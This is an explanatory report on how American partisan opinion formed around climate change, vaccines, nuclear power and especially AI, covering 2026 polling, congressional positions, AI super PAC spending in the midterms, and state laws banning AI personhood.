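### Climate change, modified food and nuclear power

Gallup and Pew Research Center polls show that opinion has developed differently on three subjects. Their questions differ, so the trends are more informative than the exact size of each partisan gap.

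| Opinion | Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of global warming have already begun (Gallup) | 2001 | About 60% | About 50% |
| | 2010 | About 70% | About 30% |
| Genetically modified foods are worse for health (Pew) | 2016 | 40% | 39% |
| The country should build more nuclear power plants (Pew) | 2020 | 37% | 53% |
| | 2025 | 52% | 69% |

The partisan gap on climate change roughly quadrupled in nine years, mostly because Republicans became more skeptical. Many people blame oil companies and conservative think tanks for spreading doubt. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested another explanation, that Republicans were reacting against Democrats. They measured climate skepticism from 1986 to 2014 with nearly 200 polls and used software to analyze news coverage from the same period. Skepticism rose and fell with cues from politicians, especially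 Democrats, including among Republican voters. They also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans to better test whether the cues caused skepticism.

The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, makes the same argument. Republicans heard about the dangers of climate change overwhelmingly from Democrats and liberals, and politicians can repel the other party's voters as easily as they attract their own. Republican leaders share some responsibility, because warnings from Democrats would probably have repelled fewer Republicans if more Republican politicians had repeated them. But even people who want action on a problem can make it partisan by recruiting a famous champion for it.

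Opinion also depends on the proposed remedy. Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025) found that Republicans support adapting to climate change more than limiting it. Limiting it usually means regulating or taxing energy, which many Republicans opposed long before they had heard of climate change.

The public can turn against a technology without dividing by party, as it did with genetically modified food. According to Pew, the share of Americans who considered these foods worse for health rose from 39 percent in 2016 to 49 percent in 2018. In July 2016, Congress passed a law that required labels on modified food and overrode a stricter law in Vermont. The vote was 63 to 30 in the Senate and 306 to 117 in the House. Two senators from farming states, Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, had negotiated the bill. Voters who looked to their party for a cue would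 have found politicians from both parties supporting it.

Nuclear power shows that a technology can be somewhat partisan without becoming steadily more so. Republicans have supported it more than Democrats have, as Kahan's theory would predict, but between 2020 and 2025 support rose by about 15 points in both parties and the gap stayed almost the same.

### Hepatitis B and HPV vaccines

The hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines allow a closer comparison, because both viruses can spread through sex and cause cancer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all children, and states across the country required it for school with little argument. In 2006 the CDC recommended the HPV vaccine for girls aged 11 and 12, but in all except one state, political disputes blocked laws requiring it, according to Kahan's *A Risky Science Communication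 Environment for Vaccines*. During those years, more than 90 percent of 13- and 14-year-olds had received the hepatitis B vaccine.

The obvious explanation is that the HPV vaccine raised questions about teenage sex and parents' rights. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* accepts this as part of the answer, but points out that the hepatitis B vaccine could have raised the same questions. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines—and Their Science Communication Environments*, put much of the blame on how Merck, the manufacturer, introduced its HPV vaccine, Gardasil:

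- **Fast-track approval.** Merck asked the FDA for a faster review. Only women faced a known risk serious enough to justify one, cervical cancer, so the FDA at first approved the vaccine only for them. Headlines about promiscuity followed.
- **Lobbying for mandates.** Public health boards usually decide which vaccines schools require. Merck went to state legislatures instead and paid for a campaign by Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion.
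- **The Texas order.** Governor Rick Perry, a Republican popular with religious conservatives, ordered schools to require the vaccine. Reporters then uncovered Merck's contributions to Perry's campaign, and the legislature overturned the order before anyone had received a shot under it.

Parents mostly heard about the hepatitis B vaccine from their pediatrician, but many first heard about the HPV vaccine from news stories about a political fight. Kahan and Landrum think this was avoidable. Religious conservative groups had publicly promised not to oppose the vaccine's approval if states did not make it compulsory, and the FDA approved it for boys three years later.

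An experiment by Kahan and colleagues supports part of this account. Participants read arguments about the HPV vaccine from invented health experts whose values they could guess. When the expert who seemed to share their values argued for the side they already leaned toward, and an expert with opposite values argued against it, participants became more divided. When the experts swapped sides, the division disappeared.

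The two vaccines differed in several other ways, which makes the comparison less conclusive. Hepatitis B spreads through blood and from mother to baby as well as through sex, so a doctor can recommend the vaccine without mentioning sex. Doctors came to give the hepatitis B vaccine to infants, whose parents are not yet thinking about teenage relationships. The HPV vaccine was also new and expensive. Merck's decisions to seek girls-only approval and to lobby came close together, so nobody can tell which did more damage.

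The HPV vaccine dispute did not divide neatly along party lines either. In Texas, a Republican governor issued the best-known mandate, and a Republican-majority legislature overturned it. People disagreed mainly about whether the state should compel vaccination, and many opponents of a mandate could still have had their own daughters vaccinated.

### Covid vaccines

Covid vaccines are harder for the leaders-first theory to explain. Donald Trump's first administration paid for much of their development, and Trump later urged supporters to take them. Yet by the autumn of 2021, about nine in ten Democrats had received a dose, compared with only about six in ten Republicans, according to KFF, a health research organization. This partisan gap fits Merkley and Stecula's finding better than Lenz's, because by then a Democratic president was promoting the vaccines and trying to require them for many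 workers. But Republican politicians other than Trump and conservative broadcasters were criticizing them, so Republicans were also getting cues from their own side.

The division then spread to older vaccines. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who called childhood vaccination extremely important fell from 52 percent in 2019 to 26 percent in 2024, while the share of Democrats fell only from 67 to 63 percent. The hepatitis B vaccine had stayed out of politics for decades because it was introduced quietly. But in December 2025 the CDC's vaccine advisers, whom Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had appointed that year, voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending it at birth for every baby.

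Years earlier, the Cultural Cognition Project's *The Impact of Ad Hoc Vaccine Risk Communication* had warned that this could happen. It called claims of growing public resistance to childhood vaccines false and argued that repeating them could create that resistance.

### An experiment on politicizing nuclear power

Telling people that the science behind a technology has become political can make them ignore good evidence about it. In a survey experiment on nuclear power, political scientists divided about 1,600 Americans into nine groups. Some groups read an environmental argument for nuclear power. Others read the same argument supported by a quotation from the National Academy of Sciences about a scientific consensus that deep burial can safely isolate nuclear waste.

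Some groups also read a statement that science is relatively objective. Other groups read a warning that politicians and others select and "color" scientific work to suit their agendas. Everyone then rated their support for nuclear power from 1 to 7.

| Average support | No statement about science | Science is objective | Science is politicized |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.46 | 4.56 | 4.16 |
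| Environmental argument | 4.72 | 4.88 | 4.22 |
| Environmental argument with evidence | 4.73 | 5.17 | 4.18 |

On its own, the warning lowered support by 0.30 points, which would not be statistically significant by the usual test. Its effect was clearer among people who read the argument and the evidence. They scored 4.73 without the warning and 4.18 with it, which is below the 4.46 of people who had read nothing in favor of nuclear power.

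The effect also carried over to carbon nanotubes, a material with uses in energy. Two weeks later, participants who had read the warning were about 10 percent less supportive of them. These participants also trusted policymakers 14 percent less and scientists 13 percent less. In a companion experiment, however, the warning did not cancel out a message about the health risks of nuclear power. If that holds elsewhere, politicization weakens the effect of reassuring evidence more than that of alarming evidence, and would reduce support for a new technology.

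The warning did not name a party, and the results are averages across all participants. The experiment therefore shows that politicization can reduce support for a technology, but not that it divides Democrats from Republicans.

Warning people in advance can prevent some of the damage. Bolsen and Druckman (2015), two members of the same team, reported similar experiments on fracking and carbon nanotubes in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*. People warned that someone might politicize the science were less affected when it happened and gave more weight to what scientists agreed on.

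### Whether the pattern is more than hindsight

The subjects that divided Americans seem to differ from those that did not in two ways. Well-known politicians from the two parties visibly disagreed about them, and the proposed remedies revived older disputes, such as the one over regulation.

| Subject | Politicians divided by party | Remedy revived an older dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Yes | Yes, over regulation | Strong sorting |
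| Covid vaccines | Mostly | Yes, over mandates | Strong sorting |
| Nuclear power | Partly | Yes, over industry and the environment | Moderate, stable gap |
| HPV vaccine | Partly | Yes, over sex and parents' rights | Conflict over mandates |
| Modified food | No | Partly, over labeling rules | Almost no gap |
| Hepatitis B vaccine before Covid | No | No | Little conflict |
| Nanotechnology | No | No | Little public attention |

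The first condition fits well, but it is close to a definition of a partisan issue. Disagreement between the parties' politicians explains why an issue became partisan only if the politicians moved before the voters did. Carmines and Stimson checked this order for race, and Adams checked it for abortion. The evidence on timing is much thinner for most of the technologies in the table.

With so few cases, a pattern like this can also arise by chance, especially if someone checks many possible explanations. Suppose someone has six cases and considers 20 irrelevant yes-or-no conditions, each with an even chance of matching the outcome in any one case. A given condition has a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 27 percent.

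Scholars study the party politics of climate change and Covid vaccines because these issues became partisan, while hardly anyone studies the party politics of lasers or hip replacements. A representative sample of new technologies would probably include far more that never divided the parties, so the well-known cases make partisan division look more common than it is.

Kahan and Landrum deny that their account of the HPV vaccine relies on hindsight. Public health experts warned in 2006 and 2007 that Merck's campaign would cause a political fight, and Kahan's group was running its experiments while there was still time to change course. That is a good answer for HPV, but the group's forecast about nanotechnology is harder to judge because the technology never became prominent enough to test it. According to the Nanotechnology Project, John Gastil, one of the researchers, thought it "fair to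 anticipate" that once nanotechnology had a higher profile, people might divide over it as they had over nuclear power and climate change.

AI could provide a better test, because researchers can write down their predictions before the outcome is known. They could interview the same voters every few months and track what each party's politicians say about AI, much as *Time to Wake Up* (2021) did with climate speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015. If Carmines and Stimson are right, politicians should divide by party in their speeches and votes before voters do. If Kahan is right, voters with different values should start to disagree as they learn about AI, even while party leaders agree.

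## How far AI divides the American parties

By mid-2026, most Republicans in Congress who had taken a clear position on AI favored it, while most Democrats who had taken one were critical. Their voters were less divided. Majorities in both parties thought AI was developing too fast and that the government had done too little to regulate it, but voters in the two parties disagreed about whom to trust to regulate it.

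### How the parties traded places on worry

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2021 and 2023, they were about 15 points more likely to tell the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited (Tech Brew, 2025). The difference had disappeared by June 2025, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). A year later, Democrats were more worried than Republicans, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), a comparison of five surveys. The national figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

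| More concerned than excited | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Republicans | 59% | 50% | 49% |
| All adults | 52% | 50% | 52% |

Americans overall were as worried about AI in 2026 as in 2023, but worry rose ten points among Democrats and fell ten points among Republicans. This turned a 13-point gap, with Republicans more worried, into a seven-point gap with Democrats more worried. Only about one person in ten in either party was more excited than concerned.

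President Trump's support for the AI industry probably explains some of the change among Republicans, if voters take their opinions from party leaders. It cannot explain all of the change among Democrats, whose worry had already risen from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023, under a Democratic president. The early figures also fit poorly with Kahan's theory that values come first. If the theory were right, Republicans should have been the calmer party from the start, because they are warier of regulating business.

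### Polls on pace, regulation and trust

Polls on AI vary in quality as well as in wording. Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, because anyone can join an opt-in panel, which can badly bias the results. YouGov's panel is opt-in. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, ran a June 2026 poll described in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, and advocates can choose questions likely to show support for their cause.

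The figures below on jobs come from a Reuters/Ipsos survey reported by Konduparty (2026). Those on the pace of AI development come from YouGov (2026) and from an AP-NORC survey that Labow (2026) summarized in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The others come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), a second Pew report (2026), and the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of company reputations.

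| Subject | Answer | Source, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | More concerned than excited | Roser, June | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Worry | AI could cost someone in the household a job | Konduparty, June | 61% | 47% | 14 |
| Worry | The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September (opt-in) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Pace | AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June (opt-in) | 71% | 66% | 5 |
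| Pace | AI is developing too fast | Labow, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Regulation | The government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Regulation | The government should review the most advanced models before release | Star-Telegram, June (advocacy group's poll) | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Trust | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | Pew Research Center, February | 74% | 61% | 13 |
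| Trust | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center, February | 65% | 53% | 12 |
| National leadership | It is very or extremely important for the US to lead in AI | Pew Research Center, June | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| Company image | Reputation of OpenAI | Axios, May | Lower | Higher | 12 |
| Company image | Reputation of Anthropic | Axios, May | Similar | Similar | 1 |

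The two questions about pace are nearly the same, but the partisan gap on one is more than four times the gap on the other. Republicans may have become more relaxed over the summer as Trump argued against slowing AI down. But the pollsters recruit people differently, and a change of pollster can easily move a result by several points. It would take two surveys by the same pollster to tell whether Republicans changed their views.

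### Why AI can look both bipartisan and polarizing

"Bipartisan" usually means that majorities in both parties give the same answer, while "polarizing" means that the parties' answers are far apart. An advocate could honestly use either word for AP-NORC's September result, since 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. A headline about bipartisan support is therefore not much use without the numbers for each party.

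Democrats and Republicans hardly differ on some goals for AI. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The parties also gave similar priority to protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed on two matters that had divided them before AI became a public issue. The environment mattered more to Democrats, and competition with countries such as China mattered more to Republicans.

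The parties differ more over who should act. In March 2025, Anderson and Bishop found that 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. For the European Union, the figures were 33 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats. By 2026, Democrats were therefore more eager than Republicans for regulation but less confident in the government that would have to do it.

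Voters of both parties also lack a clear favorite among American institutions to oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28 percent wanted the tech industry to do it, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. When the Annenberg center asked in early 2026 whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 15 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans chose the states. About a third of respondents were unsure. Politicians have fought bitterly over whether federal law should override state AI laws, but voters do not seem to be divided along party lines on the issue.

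Voters seem less divided than their representatives over the tools of regulation. The 12-point gap among voters on reviewing models before release is modest, but the figure comes from an advocacy group, and the poll took place about a week after Trump asked companies to submit models voluntarily. Republicans who heard about that order may have seen formal review as their own party's idea. In 2021, Jacobson and colleagues found a 29-point gap among state legislators on formal regulation.

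Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues argued in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that party has no significant effect on support for regulating AI. In their April 2025 national poll, 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation, but the difference was not significant once they adjusted for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. Ideology and party are now closely related in the United States, so adjusting for ideology removes much of the difference that party might explain. The result fits the view that liberals and conservatives disagree about regulating AI for the same reasons they disagree about regulating other industries, but it is weaker evidence that the parties agree.

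Neither party has convinced voters that it would handle AI better. In an April 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), 51 percent of registered voters chose the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans, and 84 percent of Republicans picked their own party. But in an AP-NORC poll that September, Labow reports, 39 percent of adults trusted neither party, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans. Only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party. Almost everyone in the Fox News poll named a party, which suggests that people will choose one on AI if pressed but that many have no strong preference.

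Opinion can also move in the same direction in both parties, as it did on local data centers. In the Annenberg center's surveys, opposition to building them nearby rose between early 2026 and that summer from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans. Republican opposition grew slightly more, even though the Republican president wanted more data centers. People may follow their party less when a project would be next door and might raise their electric bills.

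### Whether party labels change opinions about AI

An experiment could measure the effect of a party cue directly. Researchers would describe the same AI proposal to everyone but tell one randomly chosen group that Trump supported it, another that Democratic leaders did, and a third nothing about its supporters. Differences between the groups would come from the labels. Published experiments like this on AI appear to be rare, and none of the polls above assigned labels at random. A good experiment would need a large sample, because with 500 Republicans in each group, a difference of less than about six points could easily be due to chance.

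After the presidency changed in January 2025, Democrats became more likely than Republicans to distrust the government to regulate AI. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in the government to do so. In February 2026, under Donald Trump, the figures were 61 percent for Republicans and 74 percent for Democrats. The simplest explanation is that people were judging whoever ran the government, but AI also changed a great deal in those two years, and Democrats may also have been reacting to Trump's decisions about it.

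Democrats and Republicans also came to view companies differently. In 2024 they had similarly low confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, but by 2026 Democrats were 12 points more doubtful than Republicans. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Democrats may have concluded that the industry supported Trump after leaders of large technology companies attended his inauguration.

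The case of Anthropic makes this explanation less certain. Early in 2026 the company angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Republicans simply took their view of a company from the president, their opinion of Anthropic should have fallen. But Axios reports a partisan gap of one point, and ranks the company 15th of 100 for reputation, compared with 68th for OpenAI. Most people may not have followed the dispute, or some Republicans may have disliked surveillance as much as Democrats did.

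According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 percent in 2025 to 35 percent in 2026. This was the largest drop in any political group, though Republicans were still the group most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

Many people's opinions about AI still seem unsettled enough for cues from political parties to change them. The Annenberg center interviewed the same 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 on whether AI would be good or bad for the country, and 0.55 on local data centers. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some of the instability is ordinary survey noise, but the shift is large for such a short period.

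### Positions in Congress

In the first half of 2026, Anusha Mathur of the news outlet NOTUS collected public statements and bills to try to classify every member of Congress as generally critical of AI, generally positive, or mixed. Members who had sponsored safeguards or expressed skepticism usually went into the critical group, and those who had called for deregulation to advance AI usually went into the positive group. Mathur found enough material to place 256 of the 535 members, including 134 Democrats and 118 Republicans.

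| | Critical | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Nearly 60% | Less than 15% |
| Republicans | Less than 15% | Nearly 70% |

Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten agreed to interviews and 38 sent statements. Several Democratic offices objected that "critical" was too simple, and Mathur moved a dozen Democrats out of that group as a result. Dave Min of California, for example, had warned of "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI, but Mathur moved him to the mixed group after he sent a statement that also praised innovation. Without these changes, close to 70 percent of the Democrats would have been labeled critical, and the parties would have been almost mirror images. Only one Republican office asked for a change, saying its member was very positive about AI rather than mixed.

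The method probably makes the split look wider than it is. It leaves out members who have said nothing notable about AI, and they may hold milder views. The critical Democrats and the positive Republicans each make up less than a third of all their party's members. More importantly, Mathur's rules counted support for safeguards as criticism of AI. A member who loves the technology and wants safety tests could be classed as critical, so the results may partly measure the parties' old disagreement about regulation. Mathur acknowledged that the sorting was subjective and that few members support or oppose AI unconditionally.

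Members of both parties nevertheless told Mathur that the division was real and recent. In 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats had agreed on 85 recommendations, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, remembered it as "a really fun experience." Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said Trump's hands-off approach had set Congress back. Vince Fong, a California Republican, credited Trump with showing why the country needed to lead in AI.

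This sequence fits Carmines and Stimson's account, in which politicians divide first and voters follow. Congress went from a joint report to partisan division in about 18 months, while the gap between the parties' voters on Pew's main question was still only seven points. But the NOTUS evidence comes from a single point in time, and members' recollections of a friendlier period can't substitute for an earlier measurement. The case for the account will be much stronger if voters keep moving apart while politicians' positions stay the same.

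Bipartisan votes have also continued. The House voted 409 to 2 to pass the Take It Down Act, which targets nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year block on state AI rules. These votes are compatible with the NOTUS figures, because members can agree that a particular harm or proposal is intolerable while disagreeing about most others.

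### Divisions within each party

Republicans disagree about how strictly to regulate the AI industry. Tom McClintock of California told Mathur that the less government was involved in AI, the better. Josh Hawley of Missouri wants to keep children off AI chatbots and make AI companies comply with safety rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn campaigned on similar ideas in her run for governor of Tennessee, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom*. Vice President JD Vance had long favored light rules but was calling for stronger restrictions by the summer of 2026.

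Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and former game developer, takes a position between these groups. House Republicans made him chair of their policy committee in 2026. In June, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill that would let the federal government intervene in the release of AI models and require companies to be open about safety. It would also limit what states could do. Some AI safety advocates and people in the industry supported it.

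Trahan's part in the bill annoyed other Democrats, many of whom consider limits on state laws unacceptable. The left of the party wants to go much further than safety rules. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to data center construction. They would also give the public a half stake in the largest AI companies through a national wealth fund. Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, also called for public ownership. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed taxing large companies' use of AI.

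Public ownership also appeals to Democrats outside the party's left. Gavin Newsom, the California governor who signed one of the country's first AI safety laws, has said the federal government should own a stake in large AI companies. Other Democrats worry about falling behind China or alienating donors. Mathur found it puzzling that Democrats were more hesitant about opposing AI than Republicans were about supporting it, since labor unions and environmentalists, two of the Democrats' main constituencies, have strong reasons to object.

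These divisions give a bill's sponsor possible allies in the other party. Hawley and a progressive Democrat could support the same bill on children and chatbots, while Obernolte and a moderate Democrat could support a national safety standard. Each pair would find it harder to support the other's bill. Several AI bills can therefore have bipartisan support without any of them having enough to pass.

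### Campaign money from AI interests

AI companies and investors were also divided, and they fought each other in both parties' primaries through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks dominated. The funding and mid-June totals below come from Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* and Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

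| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, which gave $20 million to a related nonprofit |
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Spent on congressional races by mid-June | $23.5 million | $16.6 million |

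Each network had one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats. This works against partisan sorting, at least in the short run, because it rewards some politicians in each party for supporting the industry and others for restraining it. By the end of the election, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Meta and Google also funded groups active in state races.

The largest contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Days before the vote, Michigan Public reported a combined total of just over $15 million for the two sides, so either much of the money was spent in the final days or the two counts include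 different spending.

Bores came second. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The group may have spent the money mainly to warn other politicians. Molly White, a researcher who tracks technology money in elections, told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, but that the winning side could use its victory to threaten future candidates.

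That threat looked weaker after November. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost, according to a *Fortune* tally that Stan cites.

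These losses are weak evidence about AI as an issue, because Republicans did badly overall and Democrats won both chambers. Anger about data centers may have contributed. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that it helped Democrats in important races. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. But a Republican who lost by two points might have lost with or without support from an AI company. Republicans backed by Public First also lost, even though that network wants stricter rules.

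The groups' own success rates are equally hard to interpret, because a group can raise its rate by backing likely winners without changing who sits in Congress. The clearest example in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) is Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network with a similar strategy. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. In an earlier count that combined crypto and AI money, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the industries' side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the morning after the election.

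In late October, before the vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The super PAC Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, and companies can also lobby whoever wins. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, about five times what Leading the Future spent on the 2026 general election.

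## AI welfare and the bans on AI personhood

Very few voters treat AI welfare as a political issue. Even among the roughly 1 percent of Americans who name technology as the country's top problem, most are probably thinking of jobs, data centers or safety. State legislators have acted anyway, mostly to rule out legal personhood for AI. Idaho's governor signed a ban on AI personhood in March 2022, 30 days after the bill's introduction. North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have since passed bans too, and none of the four laws gives AI systems any protection.

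A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and duties, for example by owning property, signing contracts or suing. Legal personhood is different from consciousness. Corporations are legal persons, but dogs are not, even though they can suffer.

### Laws and proposals in ten states

The details below come mainly from Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022), LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2023), Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*, and AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The Oklahoma vote and the bills in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington come from The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, an essay by Tony Rost, who runs the organization The Harder Problem. The Kentucky proposal comes from James's *Proposed Kentucky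 law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

| State | Measure | What it does or would do | Votes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | House Bill 720, 2022 | Denies personhood to AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects | House 50–17, Senate 30–5 | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | House Bill 1361, 2023 | Excludes AI, environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects from the word "person" | House 85–5 | In force since April 2023 |
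| Utah | House Bill 249, 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognize personhood for AI and ten other categories | House 58–11, Senate 19–6 | In force since May 2024; challenged in court |
| Tennessee | Senate Bill 837, 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the word "person" | Senate 26–6, House 93–2 | Law since late April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | House Bill 3546, 2026 | Denies personhood to AI and other nonhuman objects | House 94–2 | Stalled in the Senate |
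| Ohio | House Bill 469, 2025 | Declares AI nonsentient and bars it from personhood, marriage and owning property | None found | Pending in spring 2026 |
| Missouri | AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act | Declares AI non-sentient for all purposes of state law | None found | Pending in spring 2026 |
| South Carolina and Washington | Bills using Utah's list | Deny personhood to AI and ten other categories | None found | Pending in spring 2026 |
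| Kentucky | Proposal, September 2026 | Confirms that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability | None yet | Announced |

Tennessee's law excludes AI only from the term "person." The law firm Orrick lists it as also excluding AI from the terms "human being," "life" and "natural person," and AI Law Wiki describes it similarly. Those descriptions match the bill as first filed, which appears in LegiPlex's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837 Latest Draft* (2025). But on April 6, 2026, the Senate replaced the whole text with a single rule about the word "person," according to LegiList's *SB 837*. The official caption of the enacted law, which FastDemocracy reproduces, also mentions only that word.

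The Senate's amendment also removed the bill's link to abortion. The original bill defined "human being" to include "the unborn human being" from fertilization onward, so a vote to deny machines personhood would also have been a vote on the status of embryos. A link to the same issue had helped defeat the cloning bills in Congress.

The senators' reasons for the change are unclear. The Senate sponsor, Mark Pody, said he lacked the votes in that chamber for a separate anti-abortion measure, according to News From The States' *Tennessee Republican won't run anti-abortion bill*. But that measure was much harder to pass than a definition, because a House amendment to it would have penalized women who had abortions.

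Republicans held 75 of the 99 seats in the Tennessee House, so at least 18 Democrats must have voted for the shorter bill. Few of those Democrats would probably have supported the original bill.

### Denying legal status and denying consciousness

All four enacted laws deny AI systems a legal status, but none declares that AI lacks consciousness. The Ohio and Missouri bills would do both. Ohio's would establish that no AI system has "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings." Rost's essay treats both kinds of measure as laws about AI consciousness, which fits the Ohio and Missouri bills much better than Tennessee's measure.

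The law can protect something without making it a person. Utah's ban on AI personhood also covers nonhuman animals, yet the state still punishes cruelty to animals. A future legislature could probably forbid some ways of treating AI systems without repealing the ban. Such a rule would be much harder to defend in a state whose law declared that AI systems cannot feel anything.

In *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* (2025), human rights lawyer Heather Alexander and philosopher Jonathan Simon agree that people should not be able to marry chatbots and that today's systems are unlikely to be conscious. But the law stops people from marrying animals without declaring that animals have no feelings, and they think a ban on marrying AI could do the same.

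They also object to the bill's definition of AI, which covers any software or machine that can simulate human-like learning or problem solving. A brain implant that restored a patient's memory might qualify, and they ask whether the patient could then legally marry. Evans (2025) reports in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* that Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity center at Cleveland State University, thought the definition would include spellcheck and GPS navigation. The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, promised to tighten the definition.

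Alexander and Simon contrast the Ohio bill with the model state law on brain death. That law relies on accepted medical standards, so doctors can improve their tests without new legislation. Under the Ohio bill, no test could establish that an AI system was conscious.

### Rivers, elephants and the Great Salt Lake

Several of the bans began as a reaction to the rights-of-nature movement, which asks governments to recognize legal rights for rivers, lakes and other natural features. Cole Christensen, the Republican who sponsored North Dakota's bill, told a committee that the idea came from a World Economic Forum article about nature becoming a legal person. Christensen then found that several rivers already had that status. The testimony turned to AI only after that, with an article suggesting that a legislature could let an AI system count as an inventor, according to the North Dakota Legislative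 Assembly's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023).

Inside Climate News' *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement* describes how activists in Utah wanted the law to recognize that the shrinking Great Salt Lake had a right to exist. Walt Brooks, who sponsored the state's personhood ban, cited a failed attempt to free an elephant from a New York zoo and a Brazilian town's successful use of legal personhood to protect a river. Opponents spoke mostly about water and animals. The Senate vote followed party lines, probably more because of the argument over the lake than any disagreement about AI.

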